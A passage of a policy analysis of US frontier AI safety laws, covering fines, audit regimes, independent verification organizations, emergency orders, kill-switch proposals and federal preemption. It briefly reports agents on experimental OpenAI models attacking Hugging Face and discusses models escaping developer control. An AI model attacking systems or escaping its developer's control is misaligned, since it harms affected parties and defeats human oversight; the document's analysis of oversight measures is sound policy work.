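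Lobbying is the most likely explanation. The San Francisco Public Press reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, softened it after technology lobbyists complained that early drafts contained too many constraints. The veto of SB 1047 presumably also made Wiener wary of sending Newsom anything too demanding.

The New York legislature removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act before passing the bill in June 2025, and before the governor became involved. As introduced, the bill would have required large developers to hire auditors and send yearly reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

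The reason is less clear than in California. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsors complained of "ferocious opposition" from technology lobbyists and venture capitalists. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, raised the practical objection that few auditors had the necessary skills. His *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025) added that if several states passed such laws and their courts interpreted them differently, a developer might need a different auditor for each state. Neither account shows what changed legislators' minds.

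New York Governor Kathy Hochul was responsible for the smaller fines. In December she replaced the whole bill with text nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislative leaders then negotiated a somewhat stronger version, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes. The maximum fine still fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

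The original fines wouldn't have deterred the example developer either, since $30 million is only 15 percent of its gain. New York gave up more when it removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes this as perhaps the most significant change. The earlier bill would also have let the attorney general seek injunctions, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). With both provisions, the state could have asked a court to stop a dangerous release, which might have cost the developer far more than any of these fines.

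### A cost of doing business

Frazier warned that a developer with large revenues would treat even a $10 million fine as a cost of doing business. He also worried that such a fine could destroy a small laboratory, and that an understaffed attorney general might sue small companies first because they have weaker legal teams. The laws that the states eventually passed mostly avoid the problem for small companies by fining only companies with revenue above $500 million. But his first criticism applies more strongly to these laws, because a $3 million fine is less than 0.6 percent of such a company's annual revenue, which is too little to change what any of them does.

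One argument for small fines is that a first law should gather information before it punishes anyone severely. The findings in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final RAISE Act, note that not all developers disclose enough and call for standardized disclosures to give the public and the government accurate information. Starting in 2029, Illinois's emergency agency must publish a yearly report, which can recommend changes to the law. By then, legislators will have seen at least some audits and could set larger fines with a better idea of what violations look like.

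Small fines can also be enough to enforce routine disclosure. Suppose filing a report late saves a developer $500,000 in staff time and legal fees, and p is 0.8 because lateness is easy to prove. The expected penalty for a first violation is up to $800,000, so filing on time is cheaper.

The argument fails when the information is damaging to the developer. In the second worked example, a developer gained $1 billion by concealing that its model had a dangerous capability. A $3 million fine gives it almost no reason to disclose that capability, which is the fact regulators most need to know. A legislature that waits for good information before raising its fines may wait a long time if the fines are too small to produce it.

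The other common defense of small fines is that larger ones could punish honest mistakes. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called SB 53's $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. If a compliant developer has a 1 percent chance of being wrongly sanctioned each year, as in the first worked example, a $3 million fine would cost it $30,000 a year on average. A fine large enough to deter skipping the safeguard, allowing for wrongful sanctions, would be $1.43 billion and would cost a compliant developer about $14 million a year on average.

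That is a good reason to keep fines for paperwork violations low, but it doesn't justify the same maximum for deliberate concealment. A statute could set one cap for late or incomplete documents and a much higher one for developers that knowingly hide a violation. Illinois courts will have to make similar distinctions anyway, because the fine depends on severity and the Act exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

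In all three states, larger fines would give developers a reason to promise less, because each developer writes the framework that the state enforces. At $3 million that incentive is weak. At $1.43 billion, the fine needed to deter the example developer with one audit a year, its lawyers would probably remove every specific commitment they could. A legislature that wanted much larger fines would first have to decide which safeguards every framework must contain.

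## The FRONTIER Act: audits that rise with the developer's size

H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would set minimum requirements for every safety framework, which Illinois avoided doing. The bill would also fine developers for each day of a violation and require more auditing of bigger developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, including the minimum requirements, within 180 days of enactment.

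### Three sizes of developer

The bill uses the same computing threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations, and then sorts developers by revenue and by spending on AI.

| Size | Revenue over the past 36 months | AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
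| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; summarize the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for ongoing assessment |

A very large developer has all the duties in the table. The example developer, with revenue of $40 billion a year, easily passes the revenue test and almost certainly spends more than $10 billion on AI over three years, so it would need both a yearly audit and an IVO.

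A developer moves up a size only if it exceeds both thresholds. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on training but earned only $40 million would therefore escape even the yearly audit, although its models might be as dangerous as any other developer's. The Under Secretary couldn't close this gap by regulation, because the bill allows that official to raise the thresholds but not to lower them.

### Following the framework and being safe enough

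The yearly audit checks whether a large developer followed its own framework. As in Illinois, the developer chooses the auditor, who doesn't need a license, and most other terms also match. But the bill gives the auditor access to records, staff and systems, whereas Illinois mentions only "materials".

An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough. A developer that follows a weak framework perfectly could pass its audit and still get a bad report from its IVO. The IVO's work also covers models that the developer uses only internally. With year-round access to systems and staff, a determined IVO could probably go beyond level 2 of the AI Assurance Levels.

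The IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or to check an earlier finding. An extra assessment by a different IVO would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, but the bill does not require such checks to be random or regular.

The standard for "good enough" is that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Much as in California, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It counts only foreseeable and material risks from a few listed dangers, such as a model helping with a weapon or escaping the developer's control.

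This standard could let a developer skip worthwhile safeguards. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits and carries $5 billion in expected catastrophic harm. If the example developer skips its $200 million safeguard, the expected harm rises by $500 million to $5.5 billion. The IVO could still call the model acceptable because the benefits far exceed the harm. Under a stricter standard, the IVO would check whether each missing safeguard would prevent more harm than it costs. The bill also gives developers a reason to exaggerate the benefits of their models, which they know better than any auditor does.

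### One adverse finding, day by day

Suppose the IVO finds that the example developer's safeguard is missing and that the model is unacceptably dangerous without it.

| Latest day | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do |
| 21 | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that is adequate |
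| 30 | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the Under Secretary its own report with the IVO's opinion |

Sending the report to both at once makes it hard for a developer to hide a finding or get the final wording softened. If officials think the published version omits too much, the Under Secretary can review the redactions and read the full report.

An earlier finding may also stop being true between reports, perhaps because retraining has given the model a new ability. The IVO then has seven days to send a supplemental report, the developer has seven days to respond, and the IVO has seven more to judge the response. This partly addresses Brundage and colleagues' concern that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within weeks. But the developer has to publish only the regular reports, so customers could keep relying on a favorable report for months after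 the IVO had withdrawn its conclusion.

If the IVO decides that the model poses an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. With or without a referral, the Secretary can issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use.

Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary normally has to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too close. The order begins as a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both take all the time allowed, the decision comes on day 40, which would leave the Secretary five days to issue a final order, since a provisional order lapses by day 45. Final orders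 last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew them only by making a new finding of imminent risk.

Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one has replaced it, except on constitutional claims. If an order wrongly suspended a model that brought in a tenth of the example developer's revenue, the company could lose about $490 million in sales over 45 days before a judge reviewed it. The developer gets a hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, but the Secretary also appoints the hearing officer.

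An order normally covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by making small changes to the model and renaming it. That tactic is a simple form of the redesign problem that Jin and colleagues study.

The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models inside OpenAI. The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggests that it might have missed that attack as a result. The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report a "loss of control" within 72 hours of learning enough to suspect one, even if nobody was harmed. But an emergency order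 would have required a finding that the models could contribute to a disaster on the scale the bill defines.

### A million dollars a day

The maximum fine for most violations is $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. This settles how to count violations, which Illinois left to its courts. If the example developer skips a safeguard it promised in its framework, 200 days of proven violation bring a maximum fine of $200 million, which equals what the developer gains in a year by skipping the safeguard.

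A fine equal to the gain deters only if punishment is certain. A violation that lasts all year brings at most $365 million in fines, the same total as under one reading of the Illinois law. The sanction probability (p) again has to exceed 55 percent, which is impossible if half of all findings go unpunished. At that rate, two IVO reports and one audit a year, each with an independent 30 percent chance of catching the violation, would give a p of 33 percent and an expected penalty of about $120 million.

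The bill could raise both parts of p. An IVO with year-round access might catch far more than 30 percent of violations. State attorneys general could also sue for the fines if they had opted in to receive developers' reports. Suppose an IVO catches 90 percent of violations, the federal attorney general acts on half of the findings, and the states act on 30 percent of the rest. Then p is 0.9 × 0.65, or about 59 percent, which is just enough.

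But the states can't always make up for a reluctant federal attorney general. A federal suit over the same violation puts a state's case on hold, and the state can resume only if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding resolution on the merits. A weak federal settlement could therefore end the state's case too.

Daily fines also change the effect of catching a violation early. The table assumes that the developer restores the safeguard as soon as someone finds the violation, and that the court imposes the maximum fine.

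| Days until the violation ends | Maximum fine | Gain so far, if it builds up evenly over the year | Gain so far, if it all comes at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $30 million | $16 million | $200 million |
| 91 | $91 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| 182 | $182 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| 365 | $365 million | $200 million | $200 million |

If the developer saves a little money each day, early detection cuts the fine and the gain in the same proportion, so the p needed to deter the developer stays at 55 percent. Early detection also shortens the time the public faces the danger.

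If a developer gains by releasing a model before a rival does, early detection makes the violation more profitable because it reduces the fine. An IVO that always caught the missing safeguard at its next six-monthly report would limit the fine to about $182 million, leaving the developer with a net gain of $18 million even though punishment was certain.

That is a reason to change the fine rather than audit less often. A statute could impose a fixed sum based on the developer's gain and add the daily fine to it. The fixed sum would discourage the developer from starting a violation. The daily fine would still be needed to give it a reason to stop, because a developer that expected to pay even a large fixed sum anyway would lose nothing more by continuing.

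The daily maximum is also too low to cover the harm. Skipping the safeguard causes $500 million of expected harm a year, or about $1.4 million a day. At a p of 25 percent, the fine would have to be about $5.5 million a day to match that harm. Lieu's bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day, so the maximum fine would equal the example developer's gain after 100 days.

A prosecutor might also prove several simultaneous violations. If the developer made a knowingly false statement about the safeguard in its published report on the model, and a court treated the statement as a violation that continued until corrected, two daily fines would accrue at once. The p needed over a full year would fall to 27 percent.

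### What a developer can be fined for

Section 4 of the bill, on transparency, requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and any violation of the section can bring the $1 million fine. A developer can therefore be fined just for skipping a safeguard it promised. It can also be fined for failing to hire an auditor, reporting an incident late, or knowingly publishing false information about a new model. The fine for running a model without filing the required ownership and contact details is only $10,000 a day. A court can also order the developer to comply, which Illinois's penalty section doesn't allow.

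Section 5, on IVOs, lists its own punishable acts. A very large developer can be fined for failing to retain an IVO, refusing it access, not responding to its report, ignoring a demand for an extra assessment, failing to publish the results, or misrepresenting what it has done. Failing to reduce a catastrophic risk to an acceptable level isn't on the list, and no other part of the bill makes that an offense by itself.

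The bill also does not clearly require a developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about them, but it could apparently answer that it intends to do nothing. The IVO would call this inadequate and the Under Secretary would hear of it by day 30, but the developer would have met its deadlines and would face no sanction.

A recommended safeguard becomes enforceable if the developer writes it into its framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving it out. The federal minimum requirements would limit this tactic, provided they named specific safeguards.

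The Under Secretary might also try to make corrective action mandatory by regulation. The bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but this phrase is in a list of rules for IVOs and may refer to the IVO's own mistakes. Neither list of punishable acts includes breaking a regulation, so a prosecutor would have to connect the breach to one of the duties in the bill itself.

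An emergency order is the surest way to make inadequate safety punishable. Anyone bound by an order who breaks it faces a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. Willful violators, including executives who direct a violation, risk up to ten years in prison.

The civil fine alone might not make a developer obey an order. The example developer earns about $110 million a day, so if an order covered all its products, the maximum fine for one violation would be less than a tenth of the revenue it kept by ignoring the order. The threat of prison matters more here, and so does the court's duty to order compliance once the attorney general has shown a violation.

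How much the emergency power adds depends on the meaning of "imminent". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, and the bill defines an imminent one as "present or impending". Under a literal reading, a model that poses such a risk today qualifies, even if any disaster is years away. The half a percentage point of added risk in the second worked example might then be enough for an order. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require a disaster to be close. Until it was, a developer could lawfully run a model that its IVO considered unacceptably dangerous.

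The list in Section 5 also seems to contain a drafting error. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, even though that subsection imposes no duties on developers. But it omits the duties to keep the full IVO report for five years and to show it to federal officials on request. The attorney general could still ask a court to enforce those duties, but a developer that destroyed the report would apparently not owe the daily fine.

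### The IVO's license and its immunity

To get a license, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its methods and the qualifications of its staff. The bill lets the developer choose its IVO, and presumably the developer also pays, so even an IVO that is independent of the industry has an incentive to keep that developer as a client.

The threat of losing its license counteracts that pressure on the IVO. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models that the IVO verified turn out to be unacceptably dangerous. The IVO can keep it by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to carry out. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, a loss of independence and outdated methods.

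This is close to the scheme that Bova and colleagues recommend, in which an auditor loses money for missing a violation. Suppose a license earns an IVO $10 million a year in profit, and the IVO expects to keep it for ten years. Losing it would cost the IVO $100 million, ignoring interest. If a dishonest report would win the IVO another contract worth $5 million, the expected loss exceeds that gain once the chance of losing the license is above 5 percent.

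The rule may also encourage excessive warnings, because an IVO that lists every conceivable weakness, with a fix for each, is better protected than one that lists only the few that matter. The wish to please the client would encourage fewer warnings, and it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger. Under the rule, even a careful IVO could lose its license over a danger that no known test would have found.

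In practice, the Under Secretary may hesitate to revoke a license if only three or four IVOs are licensed, because losing one could leave a developer with nobody qualified to assess it. The bill calls for a yearly report to Congress on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence, which would at least show whether there were too few.

The liability rule is much more lenient than the licensing rule. If a catastrophic risk from an assessed model becomes a disaster, nobody can sue the licensed IVO for the losses, however careless it was. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which victims must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the bill and the regulations can't be guilty of willful misconduct, whatever else the victims prove. If a disaster destroyed $100 billion of property without injuring anyone, nobody could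 sue the IVO, even if it had lied. Victims could still sue the developer, which gets no immunity.

The two rules complement each other reasonably well. An IVO with $50 million in assets is judgment-proof against a $100 billion claim, so the threat of such a claim would do little to make it more careful and might keep it out of the business. A license can be revoked before any disaster, and a small firm can actually suffer that loss.

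But the threat of revocation does not deter an IVO that already plans to leave the market, and its owners keep the fees they have earned. The immunity is also much broader than the limited protection for good-faith auditors that Brundage and colleagues suggest. Liability for gross negligence, capped at a few years' fees, would give a departing IVO some reason to be careful without threatening to bankrupt it. The bill forbids IVOs to make knowingly false statements but sets no fine for doing so, which seems a strange omission when a developer could be fined $1 million a day for the same thing.

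Fathom, which welcomed the bill, hopes it will create a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could lower prices and improve methods, but it could also help developers find the most lenient IVO. The outcome depends on the minimum requirements for assessments, which the Under Secretary would have to write.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, usually for 30 days. That is a form of release approval, and it would cover the biological and nuclear risks for which a government tester has the clearest advantage. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs could still examine the rest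 of the company.

### What happens to the state laws

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes the ban as limited to the functions the bill itself takes over.

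The word "new" may exempt laws already in force, but the bill also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, which suggests that it covers existing laws too. If so, Illinois could no longer require its yearly audit. General laws that don't target AI developers would still apply, so California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance.

The broad reading is more troubling because the ban would apply from enactment, while the federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor would begin a year later. For at least a year, developers might face no audit requirement from either level of government. Very large developers would have a year to retain an IVO after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client, so an administration that disliked the policy could postpone this duty indefinitely by licensing nobody.

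Critics had attacked preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, before the bill existed. The bill grew out of a broader draft, released by Obernolte and Trahan in June, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said at the time that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a letter that month, 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the preemption to get state measures struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

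One of them, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The ban in H.R. 9925 is narrower than the freeze in the draft, but it has no end date, so his objection is now stronger.

The June draft also included protections for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but H.R. 9925 has none. The bill would give members of the public a confidential way to report incidents, which employees could presumably use, but it would not stop their employer from firing them. Insiders are often the best source of evidence when a developer has altered its records, so this omission probably lowers p most for the worst violations.

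Technology companies argue that different state rules cost too much. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate doesn't measure the cost of audits.

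CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, also told the December panel that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. That is a fair point about many AI laws, but this bill's audits apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. If the example developer's yearly audit and two IVO reports cost $3 million each, the $9 million total would equal about two hours of its revenue.

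Schruers's better objection to audits was that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures and by what standard. He suggested using established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The bill instead lets each IVO propose its own tests, subject to federal approval. This makes sense while methods are changing quickly, but two IVOs could reach different conclusions about the same developer, each correct under its own approved plan.

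### The bill in December 2026

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan had recorded no further action by September 9. In November, the Democrats won majorities in both chambers, which gave Trahan a reason to change the bill. On November 19 she released an outline under which federal law would set only a minimum, or "floor". It would override weaker state laws but leave in force those that protected people better. She had not published the full text by the end of the month.

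Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject federal standards that act as a ceiling, so a federal floor would meet his main objection. It would also create a dispute about which laws are more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. Illinois has much smaller fines than the federal bill, but its auditors check more than the framework, including the developer's quarterly risk summaries. A court might have to compare the laws provision by provision, and developers might pay for both audits.

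*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would also require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

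*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes support for frontier safety rules in both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican president faces a Democratic Congress. At the December panel, Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center didn't expect one to be signed by then. If the president signed the FRONTIER Act in December 2027 with its current deadlines, the first federal audits would be due in December 2028, almost a year after Illinois's audit requirement is scheduled to begin.

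## California: registered auditors and legal credit for being audited

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers retain an IVO. California already has a law on IVOs, but it doesn't require developers to retain one. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law, and SB 813, which lets better-qualified auditors apply for a state credential. Both laws cover all kinds of AI, not only frontier models. Developers have an incentive to be audited because a court can take an audit into account if someone later sues over harm from a model.

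### Who may audit

From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, meaning one that checks the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A covered audit of a frontier developer would most obviously check compliance with SB 53. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks might not count.

Auditors register mainly by submitting information to the state's Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the law, lists what they must submit, including their certifications, the laws they audit against and a description of their procedures. The agency publishes this information, but the law doesn't require it to test auditors' competence.

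The rules on independence are stricter. An auditor can't take a job if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, although reasonable pay for the audit is allowed. It can't audit systems it helped build, or assign anyone to the audit who had a major role in the audited work while employed by the developer in the past 12 months. Individual auditors can't look for a job with the developer during the audit. Earlier versions of the bill also barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterward, but legislators dropped that rule.

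The auditor's signed report must describe the audit's scope and results, suggest fixes where appropriate, and say whether the developer followed its own safety rules. It must also list anything the auditor didn't assess or wasn't allowed to see. The auditor must keep the report and the supporting evidence for at least ten years. The report goes to the developer, but unlike Illinois's law, AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

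Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, and audit firms can't retaliate against employees who do. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general, but the law sets no fine. Licensed accountants satisfy most of the rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints about them. That avoids duplicate rules, though the board presumably knows little about AI.

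### The optional credential

To become an IVO, an auditor must show the agency that it can assess the risks of AI systems and choose suitable methods for doing so. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the companies it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, taking into account problems such as misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Each IVO reports yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding, but not on what it found at particular companies.

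SB 813 sets no minimum level of safety for models. A mid-2026 version would have created a commission to publish minimum and advanced standards, according to the California Assembly. Under the final law, the agency identifies standards with help from working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the systems well but have an interest in standards their employers can easily meet.

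### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A judge or jury can consider the audit and still hold the developer liable. Mondaq says the phrase's exact meaning is unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

An early version of SB 813 came close to granting developers immunity, which would have ended a victim's case however careless the developer had been. It made certification an "affirmative defense", so a developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by proving that its model was certified at the time. A later version created a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions.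 The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026).

The remaining benefit is modest. A developer sued for negligence would probably offer a good audit as evidence of its care anyway, and the new clause mainly makes it harder for the victim to have that evidence excluded. The clause might do more under strict liability, where the developer's care usually doesn't matter, but courts would have to decide whether it does.

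The clause applies to any audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813, even if the auditor wasn't an IVO or the developer didn't pass. An audit can therefore help the victim instead of the developer, particularly if it recorded a danger that the developer never fixed.

### When an audit pays for itself

Let L₀ be the developer's expected liability without an audit and L₁ its expected liability after an audit and any repairs. Let c be the cost of the audit and r the cost of fixing what it finds. The developer submits to an audit when

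L₀ − L₁ > c + r

As in the second worked example, the developer saves $200 million by skipping its safeguard and can pay at most $60 billion in damages. Suppose the chance of a $100 billion disaster is 1 percent without the safeguard and 0.5 percent with it, and that victims win in court 60 percent of the time if the developer had no audit and 50 percent if it had a favorable one. An audit costs $3 million.

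| The developer's choice | Expected liability | Cost of audit and safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit, no safeguard | $360 million | $0 | $360 million |
| Safeguard, no audit | $180 million | $200 million | $380 million |
| Audit finds the gap, developer restores the safeguard | $150 million | $203 million | $353 million |

Without the legal credit, restoring the safeguard would cost the developer $20 million more than it saved, but with the credit the developer comes out $7 million ahead. Even a modest effect on juries can therefore change whether the developer restores the safeguard.

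The margin disappears quickly if lawsuits are less likely to succeed. If an audit always cuts the victims' chance of winning by a sixth, as it does here, the audit and repair pay for themselves only when victims would otherwise win more than 58 percent of the time. If victims would otherwise win only 10 percent of the time, the developer would spend $203 million to save $35 million in liability, and if they would never win, legal credit would be worth nothing.

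The incentive also fails for the largest disasters, because the developer can't pay for them. If the disaster were ten times as costly and a tenth as likely, every liability figure in the table would fall by 90 percent, but the audit and the safeguard would cost the same.

Voluntary audits will probably attract the developers that need them least. A developer that already runs the safeguard could spend $3 million on an audit and cut its expected liability by $30 million. A developer that doesn't intend to fix its problems has good reason to avoid an audit. If an audit recorded the missing safeguard and this raised the victims' chance of winning to 90 percent, the developer's expected liability would rise from $360 million to $540 million.

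Developers may have other reasons to be audited. SB 813 directs the agency to accept audits done under similar rules where practicable, so a developer already paying for the yearly audit in Illinois might get credit in California at little extra cost. Mondaq advises investors to ask whether a company has been audited and how it dealt with the findings.

### The fear of lenient auditors

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit, as the source of the bill. Supporters of this approach want a market of auditors who compete to develop better methods and can revise them faster than a legislature can amend a law. *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, an opinion piece by policy researcher Keller Scholl, traces a similar idea to Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In their model, the government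 sets safety standards and licenses auditors, and developers that opt in get partial protection from liability.

Scholl thinks that developers would shop for the most lenient auditor, as banks shopped for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a competitor. The government certified the agencies, but any penalty for an inflated rating was years away and too small to threaten them, while a strict agency lost business immediately. Scholl also notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

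The example developer would have the same temptation. The table compares an honest audit, after which the developer restores the safeguard, with a lenient one that overlooks the gap. The victims' chances of winning under the two abandoned versions of the bill are invented or simplified.

| Legal effect of a favorable audit | Victims' chance of winning | Total cost with an honest audit | Total cost with a lenient audit |
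|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence (final law) | 50% | $353 million | $303 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 25% | $278 million | $153 million |
| Complete defense | 0% | $203 million | $3 million |

Stronger legal credit makes an honest audit more attractive than no audit, but it makes a lenient audit even more attractive. The advantage of choosing a lenient auditor over an honest one grows from $50 million under the final law to $200 million under a complete defense. Removing the stronger protections was the legislators' best answer to critics' concern that developers could gain immunity too easily.

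The rules on reports and records also help, because a victim's lawyers could probably obtain both during a lawsuit. Suppose exposing a lenient audit raised the victims' chance of winning to 80 percent. The developer would then prefer the honest audit if it thought the chance of exposure was above about 28 percent. Keeping the evidence for ten years matters because the harm may come long after the audit.

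But under both laws, the developer still chooses its auditor. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both laws, has pointed to the conflict of interest when evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Similar independence rules failed in Gujarat, and California has no back-checks either. Losing an IVO designation is also a limited threat, because the developer could hire a registered auditor that never had one.

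Competition improves audits only if the people who rely on them can tell good ones from bad. Since California's reports can stay private, customers and investors may see only that an audit took place. Publishing the list of what the auditor couldn't examine would let a strict auditor compete on something besides price.

### The executive order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, instead of January 1, 2028, and open the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, instead of January 1, 2029. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

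The order also asked for advice on stronger laws, which might require large frontier developers to host IVOs onsite for periodic audits and have their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified. Developers might also need a "kill switch" for frontier models, with ongoing testing by an IVO, and have to report more incidents in which they lose control of a model. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that Newsom vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047.

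An IVO working inside the company could notice a change to an internal model that an IVO visiting once a year would miss, but it would also depend more heavily on one client. SB 813 forbids operational dependence on the company being assessed, so the onsite IVO would need its own equipment and probably a contract that the developer couldn't easily end.

Newsom released the recommendations on November 18. Under them, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. These proposals go well beyond a voluntary market. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report.

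The plan also addresses auditors' conflict of interest. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license IVOs and consider assigning them to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. With mandatory audits alone, the example developer would still have a $50 million incentive to choose a lenient auditor. State assignment would remove most of that incentive, especially if the state also controlled the auditor's pay and reappointment.

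Another proposal, a state surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, could discourage thorough audits. The money would fund CalCompute, a public computing service. A 10 percent surcharge, for example, would add $300,000 to a $3 million audit but only $50,000 to a $500,000 one. A flat charge on each developer could raise the same money without rewarding them for buying cheaper audits.

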